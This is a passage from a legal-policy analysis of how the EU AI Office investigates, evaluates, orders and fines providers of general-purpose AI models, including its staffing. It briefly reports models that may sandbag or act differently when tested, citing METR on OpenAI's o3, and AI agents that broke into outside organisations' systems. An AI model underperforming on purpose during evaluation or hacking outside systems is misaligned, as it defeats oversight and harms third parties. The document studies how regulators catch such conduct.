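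The Lyon company can complain directly because it is a downstream provider. Its complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions it thinks the Seattle company has broken, and explain why. Identifying a breach could be difficult, because the duties that apply to every model concern documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright and training data. Misreading a decimal comma doesn't in itself breach any of these duties. The Lyon company would have a better case if the Seattle company had known about the fault and left it out of the information it gave its customers.

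The company also has to give its name when it complains through the European Commission's channel for downstream providers, although the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, warned that a model provider could retaliate by raising its prices, giving the complainant worse access or cutting it off. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wanted an explicit rule protecting complainants' identities. The final regulation protects "business secrets and other confidential information" without mentioning complainants. Even if that wording covers their names, the Seattle company could probably guess who had complained if only a few French medical apps used its model.

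The scientific panel can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* shows that an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. That means at least 31 experts when all seats are filled. This requirement should prevent frivolous alerts, but it could also delay an urgent one. The Commission can decide not to act on an alert.

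Finally, the AI Office can get information from whistleblowers. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a reporting channel in late November 2025 for people professionally connected to providers, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

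For the first eight months, people who used the whistleblower channel had no legal protection if they broke a confidentiality agreement and their employer retaliated. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning about this and its statement that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect such reports from 2 August 2026. The directive may not help an engineer who works in Seattle under an American contract very much. That engineer might still be the Office's best source, because an insider may know about test results that the company has never shown to a regulator.

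### Talks before demands

The AI Office would probably begin by talking to the Seattle company. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. This makes sense for a misread decimal comma, because the company's engineers could probably fix the fault faster than the Office could prove it, and patients would be safer sooner.

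In informal talks, the provider decides what to share. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant, even about the training data summary that the Act requires them to publish (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

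Both examples date from before the Office could compel companies to cooperate, and companies may be more helpful now. But a company that expects the Office to keep talking rather than use its powers still has little reason to respond quickly.

The Act also lets the Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before demanding information or access to a model, but doesn't require it. If the Office wants to test the model, the dialogue covers the provider's own testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing such risks.

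The Commission normally has five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Under the July regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, as does a request for information or access. The total cannot normally exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Seattle company therefore could not easily escape a fine by prolonging the dialogue.

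### The request for information

If the talks fail, the Commission can send a formal request under Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask for two things:

- the documentation that the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55
- any additional information that the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act

The Commission could ask the Seattle company for its technical documentation and the information it gave to downstream providers. It could also ask whether the company had tested the model on French medical questions and when it first heard about the fault. These additional questions must be necessary for assessing compliance, so the Commission could not demand the company's entire email archive in the hope of finding a violation.

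The scientific panel cannot demand information from a provider itself. If it needs information for its work, it can make a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then ask the provider. The answers could help the panel decide whether an alert is justified.

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Article 91 doesn't fix a standard deadline. Under the July regulation, the Commission must consider the interests of everyone concerned when it sets one, and it can grant an extension if the company gives good reasons before the deadline.

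The company or its EU representative must answer. A lawyer may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible if the information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can fine it for any of the three. The Seattle company could therefore be fined if it sent ten accurate reports of tests in which the model read French doses correctly but withheld the one in which it failed. Refusing to answer is also "finable on its own", Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

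The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the slightly confusing title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the 2026 rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request". Article 91 has no such category for models and requires the provider to supply the information, so a model provider would be unwise to treat the title as permission to ignore the letter.

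Documents are limited as evidence because the provider wrote most of them. If the Seattle company never tested its model on French prescriptions, its files may be complete and honest without mentioning the fault, so someone would have to test the model to find it.

### When the Office can test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second, which applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The words "in particular" mean that the Office can also act without an alert, and it doesn't need to request information first.

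The requirement to ask for information first therefore limits the Office much more with ordinary models than with the most capable ones. If the Office feared that a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid, it could move straight to testing. Testing the Seattle company's model would be harder to justify. If the model is ordinary, the Office must show that the company's answers were insufficient for judging compliance. If it belongs to the systemic-risk class, the Office could investigate directly only if the fault were a systemic risk, which the Act defines as specific to the most advanced capabilities. Misreading a comma is unlikely to qualify, since a much weaker model could make the same mistake.

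The Commission might have more trouble getting access to an ordinary model with a dangerous fault than to a frontier model that had not yet harmed anyone. This makes some sense, because the legislators wrote the heavier rules for dangers such as cyberattacks and left most product safety to the rules for AI systems. But a fault in an ordinary model could injure many patients.

Having to consult the AI Board first could also delay the AI Office in an urgent case, because Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's advice.

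### What access includes

An API, the simplest kind of access that Article 92 mentions, would be enough to test how a model handles the decimal comma. An evaluator could send the model a few thousand French questions about doses and count the mistakes. The Office might do this as a paying customer, but formal access would let it test at the scale it needed and without the provider watching.

For deeper access, the Act gives only source code as an example, but the Commission's regulation is much more specific. The access that the Commission can demand may include:

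- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The Commission must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. It can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so the provider can't offer a connection too slow to use. If necessary, it can make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, so the provider can't see which questions they asked and prepare the model for them.

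This deeper access is valuable because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Uuk cites METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR said that its setup for testing OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal reasoning has a better chance of catching deliberate underperformance, although methods for doing so are still imperfect.

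Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without its safety measures. A model that refuses to give instructions for making a weapon may still be able to produce them, and someone may eventually get around the refusal. The final text does not mention versions without safety measures. It probably covers them if the provider's employees can use them, but a provider might argue that these versions are not part of the model it put on the market.

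The regulation also does not set a minimum length for an evaluation. Uuk wanted longer periods for models with systemic risk, because outside evaluators widely agree that thorough testing takes time. The Commission can allow that time in each case, but it will have to justify the length to a company that wants the evaluation to end sooner.

The Office is still working out how to use the most intrusive kind of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop's questions include how long the access should last, how to settle disputes about its scope, and what the evaluators may publish. Because such basic questions are still open, the Office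 seems unlikely to rely on this method for an early case.

#### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, recruit others through an open call or a standing list, or hire evaluators under the EU's procurement rules.

When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end an appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

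The March 2026 draft contained no duty to declare interests, which Uuk criticised. The final text added the duty but did not adopt Uuk's proposal to bar experts from working for a provider for a year after an evaluation. An expert could therefore test the Seattle company's model in May and start work there in June. The regulation also does not mention research grants or free computing time, which can make an academic dependent on a company without an employment contract.

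The European Medicines Agency is stricter and excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. A similar rule for AI might exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. Uuk accepted this and proposed looser rules on past employment until August 2028 and tighter ones afterwards.

### How a case proceeds

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission's regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The regulation covers evaluations and "proceedings", the formal stage that can end in a fine.

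The Commission can demand information and test a model before it opens proceedings, so it could investigate the Seattle company for months without announcing a case. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before proceedings begin, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only preliminary evidence of a breach, but there must also be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Wrong doses of medicine might pose such a risk, even if it remained difficult to show preliminary evidence of a breach.

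Uuk called the restriction of interim measures to the period before proceedings arbitrary, since the Commission could discover a new danger during a long investigation. The final regulation kept the limit, so after opening proceedings the Commission would have to use its ordinary powers to order changes.

If the Commission believes the company has broken the rules, it sends preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus supporting evidence, and can ask to see the file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file except internal and certain confidential papers. Before dropping a case that began with a downstream provider's complaint, the Commission must let the complainant comment.

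The hospital has no such right and might never learn what the evaluators found. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, even in summary, and has no procedure for outside researchers or civil society groups to submit evidence. Uuk had asked for both. Providers have good reason to keep details secret, especially if publication would help someone misuse a model. But without published findings, it will be difficult to judge whether the Office tests models well.

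### What signing the code of practice changes

Providers can use the code of practice, a voluntary document from 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs tells the Office in advance how it intends to comply, so an inquiry can concentrate on whether it has done what it promised. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the same duties.

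The Commission has said it will also scrutinise the two groups differently. Christoph reports that, under its guidelines, signatories will receive "increased trust", while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. If the Seattle company had not signed the code, it might have to explain its whole approach to testing before the Office reached the question of decimal commas, whereas a signatory could point to the relevant part of the code and answer that question alone.

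This is a reasonable way to save time, but it is Commission policy. Articles 91 and 92 contain no separate rules for signatories, so the Commission can send them the same requests as other providers and test their models on the same grounds. Article 89 expressly lets the Office monitor whether signatories follow the code.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop some of the most capable models. If the policy of "increased trust" led to fewer checks, the Office would look less closely at companies whose models may carry the greatest risks. Asking more questions of Meta, which has not signed, would not make up for that.

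The 2026 amendments partly protect against this. Under the text published by the European Parliament and Council, the Commission and the AI Board must regularly evaluate whether codes achieve their objectives, and the Commission must publish its assessment of their adequacy. These evaluations may reveal weaknesses in a code but won't necessarily reveal that a signatory is ignoring it.

### Release and internal use

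A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now demand to evaluate models "before regional release", but Article 92 contains no such rule. The Office may know about a powerful model before its release, because a provider has to tell the Commission once it is clear that a model under development will fall into the systemic-risk class. The Office can then ask about the model in its dialogues with the provider, but the provider can release it without waiting for the Office to finish.

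It is less clear whether the Office could insist on testing an unreleased model. Article 92 doesn't expressly limit evaluations to released models. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out unreleased research models and prototypes, and Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, excludes most research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A provider could use both provisions to resist an early evaluation.

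The same uncertainty affects models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role". Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume such models fall outside the Act. Companies could object that the Act excludes research, but this is less convincing if staff use the model every day for ordinary work, which goes beyond developing or testing it. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the Office might face a legal dispute before it could test an internal model that caused an incident.

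### No searches of a model provider's offices

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can inspect the premises of a very large online platform. Neither Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act nor the July regulation gives it that power over model providers. Access to the infrastructure that hosts a model is similar, but it is for evaluating the model and doesn't allow officials to search desks or read internal messages.

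The AI omnibus gave the Office this power for AI systems under its exclusive supervision, but the legislators did not extend it to models. The Office therefore has different powers over OpenAI depending on whether it is investigating the model GPT-5 or the system ChatGPT.

| Power | GPT-5, a model | ChatGPT, a system |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
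| Question staff on the spot | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order the company to keep documents | No express power | Yes |
| Duty to publish decisions on breaches | None in the July regulation | Yes |

The lack of a power to inspect would matter most if a company hid something. A request for information works if officials know what to ask for and the company answers honestly. An inspection can turn up a message in which an engineer warned about the French doses and a manager decided to release the model anyway. Without inspections, the Office depends on a whistleblower or on the company's fear of a fine for an incomplete answer.

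An inspection power would still have helped less than it does in most other industries. Inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, and the Seattle company has none there. OpenAI has an office in Dublin, but much of the evidence about how it trained GPT-5 is probably in California.

The Office's power to inspect ChatGPT may also help it investigate GPT-5. Officials can use what they collect in an inspection for any purpose under the AI Act, including enforcing the model rules. If they found documents about GPT-5 while investigating ChatGPT, they could probably use them in a case about the model. They would still need a genuine reason to inspect ChatGPT, because OpenAI could ask the Court of Justice to annul an inspection that was only a pretext.

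## What can the Commission order, and how large can a fine be?

If the AI Office tests the Seattle company's model and confirms that it misreads French doses, the Commission can order measures under Article 93 of the AI Act and fine the company under Article 101. But the Act's text gives the Commission a clearer power to take the model off the EU market than to make the company fix how the model reads decimal commas.

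### Three kinds of order

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure where this is "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of every model provider and the rules on EU representatives
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level
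- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

"Request" is a polite word here, since the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply.

The Commission could use the first kind of order to make the Seattle company describe the fault in the information it gives to customers such as the Lyon company. It could not make the company fix how the model reads commas, because Articles 53 and 54 do not require a model to be accurate. The Commission probably could not use the second kind, since a misread comma is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

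That leaves the third kind, which Article 93 requires only to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could perhaps bar the company from supplying the model for medical products until it fixed the fault. This would give the company a good reason to fix it, but the company would also have a good argument in court that it had broken no rule and that the Commission was using a market restriction to obtain a repair the Act does not require.

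The first kind of order does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If OpenAI had no copyright policy for GPT-5, the Commission could immediately order it to adopt one. If OpenAI protected GPT-5's weights badly, which would breach Article 55, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before ordering a fix. The drafters may have assumed that the second kind of order would cover these duties. It would in many cases, but more slowly, and it is poorly suited to breaches such as failing to report a serious incident. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without evaluating the model first.

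The orders are also hard to apply to a model that was never on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Even if the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a company cannot withdraw a model it never released. An order to improve containment would be more useful but would require an evaluation first. In late November the Commission was still gathering information from the companies, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

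### Commitments in place of an order

Before ordering a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour. This saves both sides time, but other companies learn less about what the law requires because the Commission never formally decides whether the original conduct was illegal. Christoph thinks commitments could be powerful if the Office uses them early and openly, but warns that if it accepts vague promises, providers will conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

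The AI Act's rules on commitments are weaker than those in competition cases, where the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and let other companies comment. Neither Article 93 nor the July regulation requires this, so the Lyon company might have no chance to point out that a promise was useless.

The other weakness is that the AI Act doesn't expressly make breaking a binding commitment an offence in itself. Competition law does, which allowed the Commission to fine Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for failing to keep a commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browser. Under the Commission's July regulation, a broken commitment lets the Commission reopen proceedings, but it may then have to prove the original breach. The Commission could argue that a commitment counts as a "measure requested under Article 93", which would make breaking it punishable, but the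 provider would reply that it had volunteered the measure.

The Seattle company can't use this procedure if its model isn't classified as posing systemic risk. It could still promise to fix the fault, but only informally.

### What it means to recall a model

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for organisations that already have it. For models, withdrawal would presumably stop new supply and recall would cut off existing customers.

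Both are easy if the company hosts the model on its own servers. The Seattle company could block its European accounts within a day. A few customers might get around the block with an American account, but a hospital or a large company probably wouldn't risk it.

The difficulty is the harm to those customers. The Lyon company's medical app would stop working unless the company could switch to another model, which it would have to test on the same French doses. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) makes a similar point about advertising campaigns that depend on someone else's AI tools. The Commission could reduce the harm by first banning new sales and giving existing customers a few months to switch.

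If the company has published the model's weights, recall is mostly impossible. The company can remove its download page and ask other websites to delete their copies, but it can't disable copies people have already downloaded, because those run without contacting the company. Article 93 also applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to make a university in Berlin delete its copy. If a local firm had built a product on the model, a national authority could act against that product under the rules for AI systems.

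An order against an open model would therefore be most useful before release or in the first hours after it. The Commission could use interim measures to stop a release, but only with preliminary evidence of a breach, and most duties begin only when the provider places the model on the market. However, the duty to notify the Commission of a model in the most capable class can begin during development. The Commission might have grounds to stop a release if the provider had ignored that duty, but it would be harder to stop a provider that had notified it on time.

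### When the Commission can fine a provider

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine:

- breaking the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

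In each case, the Commission can fine the provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If the Seattle company's managers hid the failed test on French doses, that was intentional. If an employee left it out because nobody had checked the files, that was probably negligent. If a contractor had falsified the results so well that the company could not have noticed, the Commission should not be able to fine it.

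A provider is unlikely to avoid a fine by pleading ignorance of the law. In competition and data protection cases, the Court of Justice has accepted fines where a company could not have been unaware that its conduct was wrongful, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the law. The Court would probably apply the same test to providers of general-purpose models.

### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

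The table compares this with the maximum fines under the Digital Services Act (6% of turnover) and the GDPR (4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher).

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | AI Act maximum for model providers | Digital Services Act maximum | GDPR maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | €6 million | €20 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | €30 million | €20 million |
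| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | €2.4 billion | €1.6 billion |

The maximum fine is relatively harsh on small providers. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15% of turnover, and for a start-up with €10 million, it is 150%. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, caps fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small provider has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

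For large companies, the AI Act's maximum fine is the lowest of the three. The result is odd for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission could fine OpenAI up to 6% of its turnover for failing to assess the risks of that service, but only up to 3% for failing to assess the systemic risks of GPT-5, which could affect every product built on the model.

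It is also unclear whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. Christoph uses the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and gets a maximum fine of more than €9 billion. Competition law would support this, because it treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. But Article 101 of the AI Act refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention undertakings, so a subsidiary with little revenue of its own could argue for a much lower maximum.

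The fine may be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any binding commitments and promises under codes of practice. A provider that signed the code and made a real effort to comply might therefore get a lower fine. If it signed the code and then ignored it, the Commission could treat that as a reason to be stricter.

#### No lower limit for withholding information

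Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, including failing to comply with an information request and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph writes that the maximum for these two is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the article contains no such limit. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for a misleading answer, three times what the 1% limit would allow.

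The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to national authorities or notified bodies. The lower limit would apply if OpenAI misled the French authority about a recruitment tool, but not if it misled the Commission about GPT-5.

The higher limit makes sense for model providers. If the fine for withholding evidence were at most a third of the fine for the breach it would reveal, a company that had committed a serious breach would be better off withholding the evidence.

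#### Periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment is a charge that grows each day until a company does what the regulator has ordered. Article 101 refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" in its rule on setting the amount, and the July regulation sets time limits for imposing and collecting such payments. But neither expressly authorises the Commission to impose them or sets a daily maximum.

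The Digital Services Act does both. It allows a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay, which for a turnover of €40 billion is about €5.5 million a day. Because legislators created the penalty expressly in that act, a court would probably not infer it from a passing mention in the AI Act. The July regulation can't create it either, since the Commission cannot use a procedural regulation to add a penalty that Parliament and the Council did not create.

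The lack of a daily charge matters most if a provider refuses access to a model. The Commission can fine the provider for refusing, and perhaps again if it keeps refusing, but before each fine it must issue preliminary findings and give the provider a new chance to reply. A provider might accept one fine to delay an evaluation by six months.

### The provider's protections

A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the March 2026 draft that PPC Land described.

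Orders under Article 93 follow a different procedure. Article 94 gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance. Recital 164 of the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own procedural rules are not enough. The Commission must give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before it issues an order. It must also state the exact grounds for the order and tell the provider how and by when it can be challenged. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue the order first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

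A company that might lose access to the whole EU market can therefore get about a week less to reply than one facing a fine. The shorter period is reasonable when a model is dangerous, but less so when the dispute is about paperwork. The Commission can always allow more time.

Providers have less protection against a demand for access to a model. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that under the March draft a company could not contest the terms of access before having to comply, and the final regulation did not change this. A provider that considers a demand excessive can go to court, but risks a fine if it refuses access in the meantime and then loses.

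#### Review by the courts

Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over the Commission's fines, which means the judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. The General Court, which is part of the Court of Justice, normally hears such cases first. EU courts rarely increase fines, but the possibility may discourage a company from suing just to gain time.

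Unlimited jurisdiction covers only fines. If the Seattle company challenged an order to withdraw its model, the judges could annul the order but could not replace it with a milder one. Suing would not automatically suspend the order. The company would have to ask for a suspension and show that, without one, it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.

For a model provider, the decision on suspension may matter more than the judgment. Cases before the General Court often take two years or more, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model. If the provider wins, it can recover any fine it has paid, but its only remedy for customers lost in the meantime may be a difficult claim for damages.

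### The fine or the market?

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU and it lost them all, the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. Losing the EU market would therefore be the greater threat for most large providers, especially as customers who leave may not come back.

This comparison exaggerates the threat somewhat, because an order would normally apply to one model. The company could offer its previous model instead and keep many of its customers. If it lost only a quarter of its EU sales, the lost sales would take seven months to equal the maximum fine.

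The Commission may also hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use, and providers know this. A fine hurts only the provider, so the Commission can impose one without disabling products that rely on the model, like medical apps. A limited restriction, such as a ban on new customers, is probably the most credible threat against a large company, since it costs the provider money every day and leaves existing products working.

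Small providers have more to fear from a fine. A €15 million penalty could bankrupt a company with a turnover of €100 million, though a court might well find that amount disproportionate. A fine is also a stronger threat than a ban against a company that gives its model away, because a ban would cost the company little direct revenue and it cannot recall copies already distributed.

The Commission has five years to collect a fine after it becomes final, and it relies on the member states to enforce payment within the EU. The Seattle company has no office there, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. If the company refused to pay, the Commission might be able to seize money that European customers owed the company. Otherwise, the company would have to pay only if it wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

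## Does the AI Office have enough staff, money and expertise?

Before the Commission can fine the Seattle company or restrict its model, officials have to test the model, understand the results and be ready to defend them in court. At the end of July 2026, the two AI Office units responsible for this work together had 72 people. That is enough to question every provider and investigate a few closely, but probably not enough to test every new frontier model.

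### From 100 planned posts to 145 staff

The Commission first planned to give the AI Office about 100 staff. Around the start of February 2024, it told national diplomats that it would recruit 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 from its own departments, according to Kroet in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. It would pay for the Office by moving money within the Digital Europe Programme, which also supports cybersecurity and supercomputing.

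Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute money to fund the Office, and they wanted to be sure that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra money from the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. The Spanish Presidency had recommended the Office to these governments as an effective use of existing resources, which in practice meant taking money from other digital projects.

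In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have five units and, eventually, more than 140 staff (Soulier Avocats, *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*). The Office took about two years to reach that number. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for it but seemed to have spread them across other tasks, such as international coordination. He called the Office "massively understaffed".

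In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office wanted to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, bringing its staff to about 160. Seven months after that deadline, it had 145 people.

The two most recent figures in the table come from the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave one in a reply to a member of Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A Commission official gave the other to Soares (2026), who reports it in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

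| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff working on the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 planned | No figure | Kroet |
| May 2024 | More than 140 planned | No figure | Soulier Avocats |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | Voss |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
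| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |

The AI safety unit oversees the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its staff at 36, two days before the official said 38. The New York Times found about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These figures are compatible, since people join and leave.

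The other half of the Office mostly does work other than enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists units for robotics, innovation policy, "AI for Societal Good", and health and life science. Some of these people could probably help with a case about a medical app, but the Commission didn't hire them to investigate companies. The total of 145 staff is therefore about twice the number of enforcers.

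### The posts planned for 2027

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's new enforcement tasks, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reports in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that about 40 contract positions should become available during 2027, so the Office began enforcement without the extra staff. However, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the new staff as a team that the EU was already rolling out.

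In November 2025 the Office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The Commission may intend to fill the remaining posts by moving existing staff.

With 38 more people, the two units would have 110. Voss wanted them to have more than 200 by the end of 2025. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

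Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the number is hard to assess. It is unclear how many of the current 72 staff would count towards it, because the compliance unit also works on the rules for AI systems. Even if all of them count, the Office would need to more than double its supervisory staff in about three years.

### What slows recruitment

Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found AI Office job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

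The AI Office's safety unit hired Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, as its first employee. It also recruited Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Presumably none of them came for the money, so the Office can attract good people who want to do this work, provided it hires them before other employers do.

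The AI Office's hiring process often takes too long. It lasts several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The Commission could shorten the process much more easily than it could match San Francisco salaries.

Staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most American and British researchers. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few Europeans have the right skills, and that many of those who do move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission also tries to balance nationalities within this small group. Baneth thought this was more likely an unspoken political preference than a formal rule.

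These problems also left two senior posts, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, still vacant in September 2025, a month after the duties for model providers began. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024, but the Commission announced an appointment only as enforcement began in August 2026. The Office therefore spent the whole preparatory year without the person who was supposed to guide its testing.

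Gardhouse and colleagues think the shortage is worst for expertise in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents were responsible for the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, so the Office is short of the people it would most need to investigate them.

National authorities are unlikely to make up for what the AI Office lacks. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that pay more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

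### Help from outside the Office

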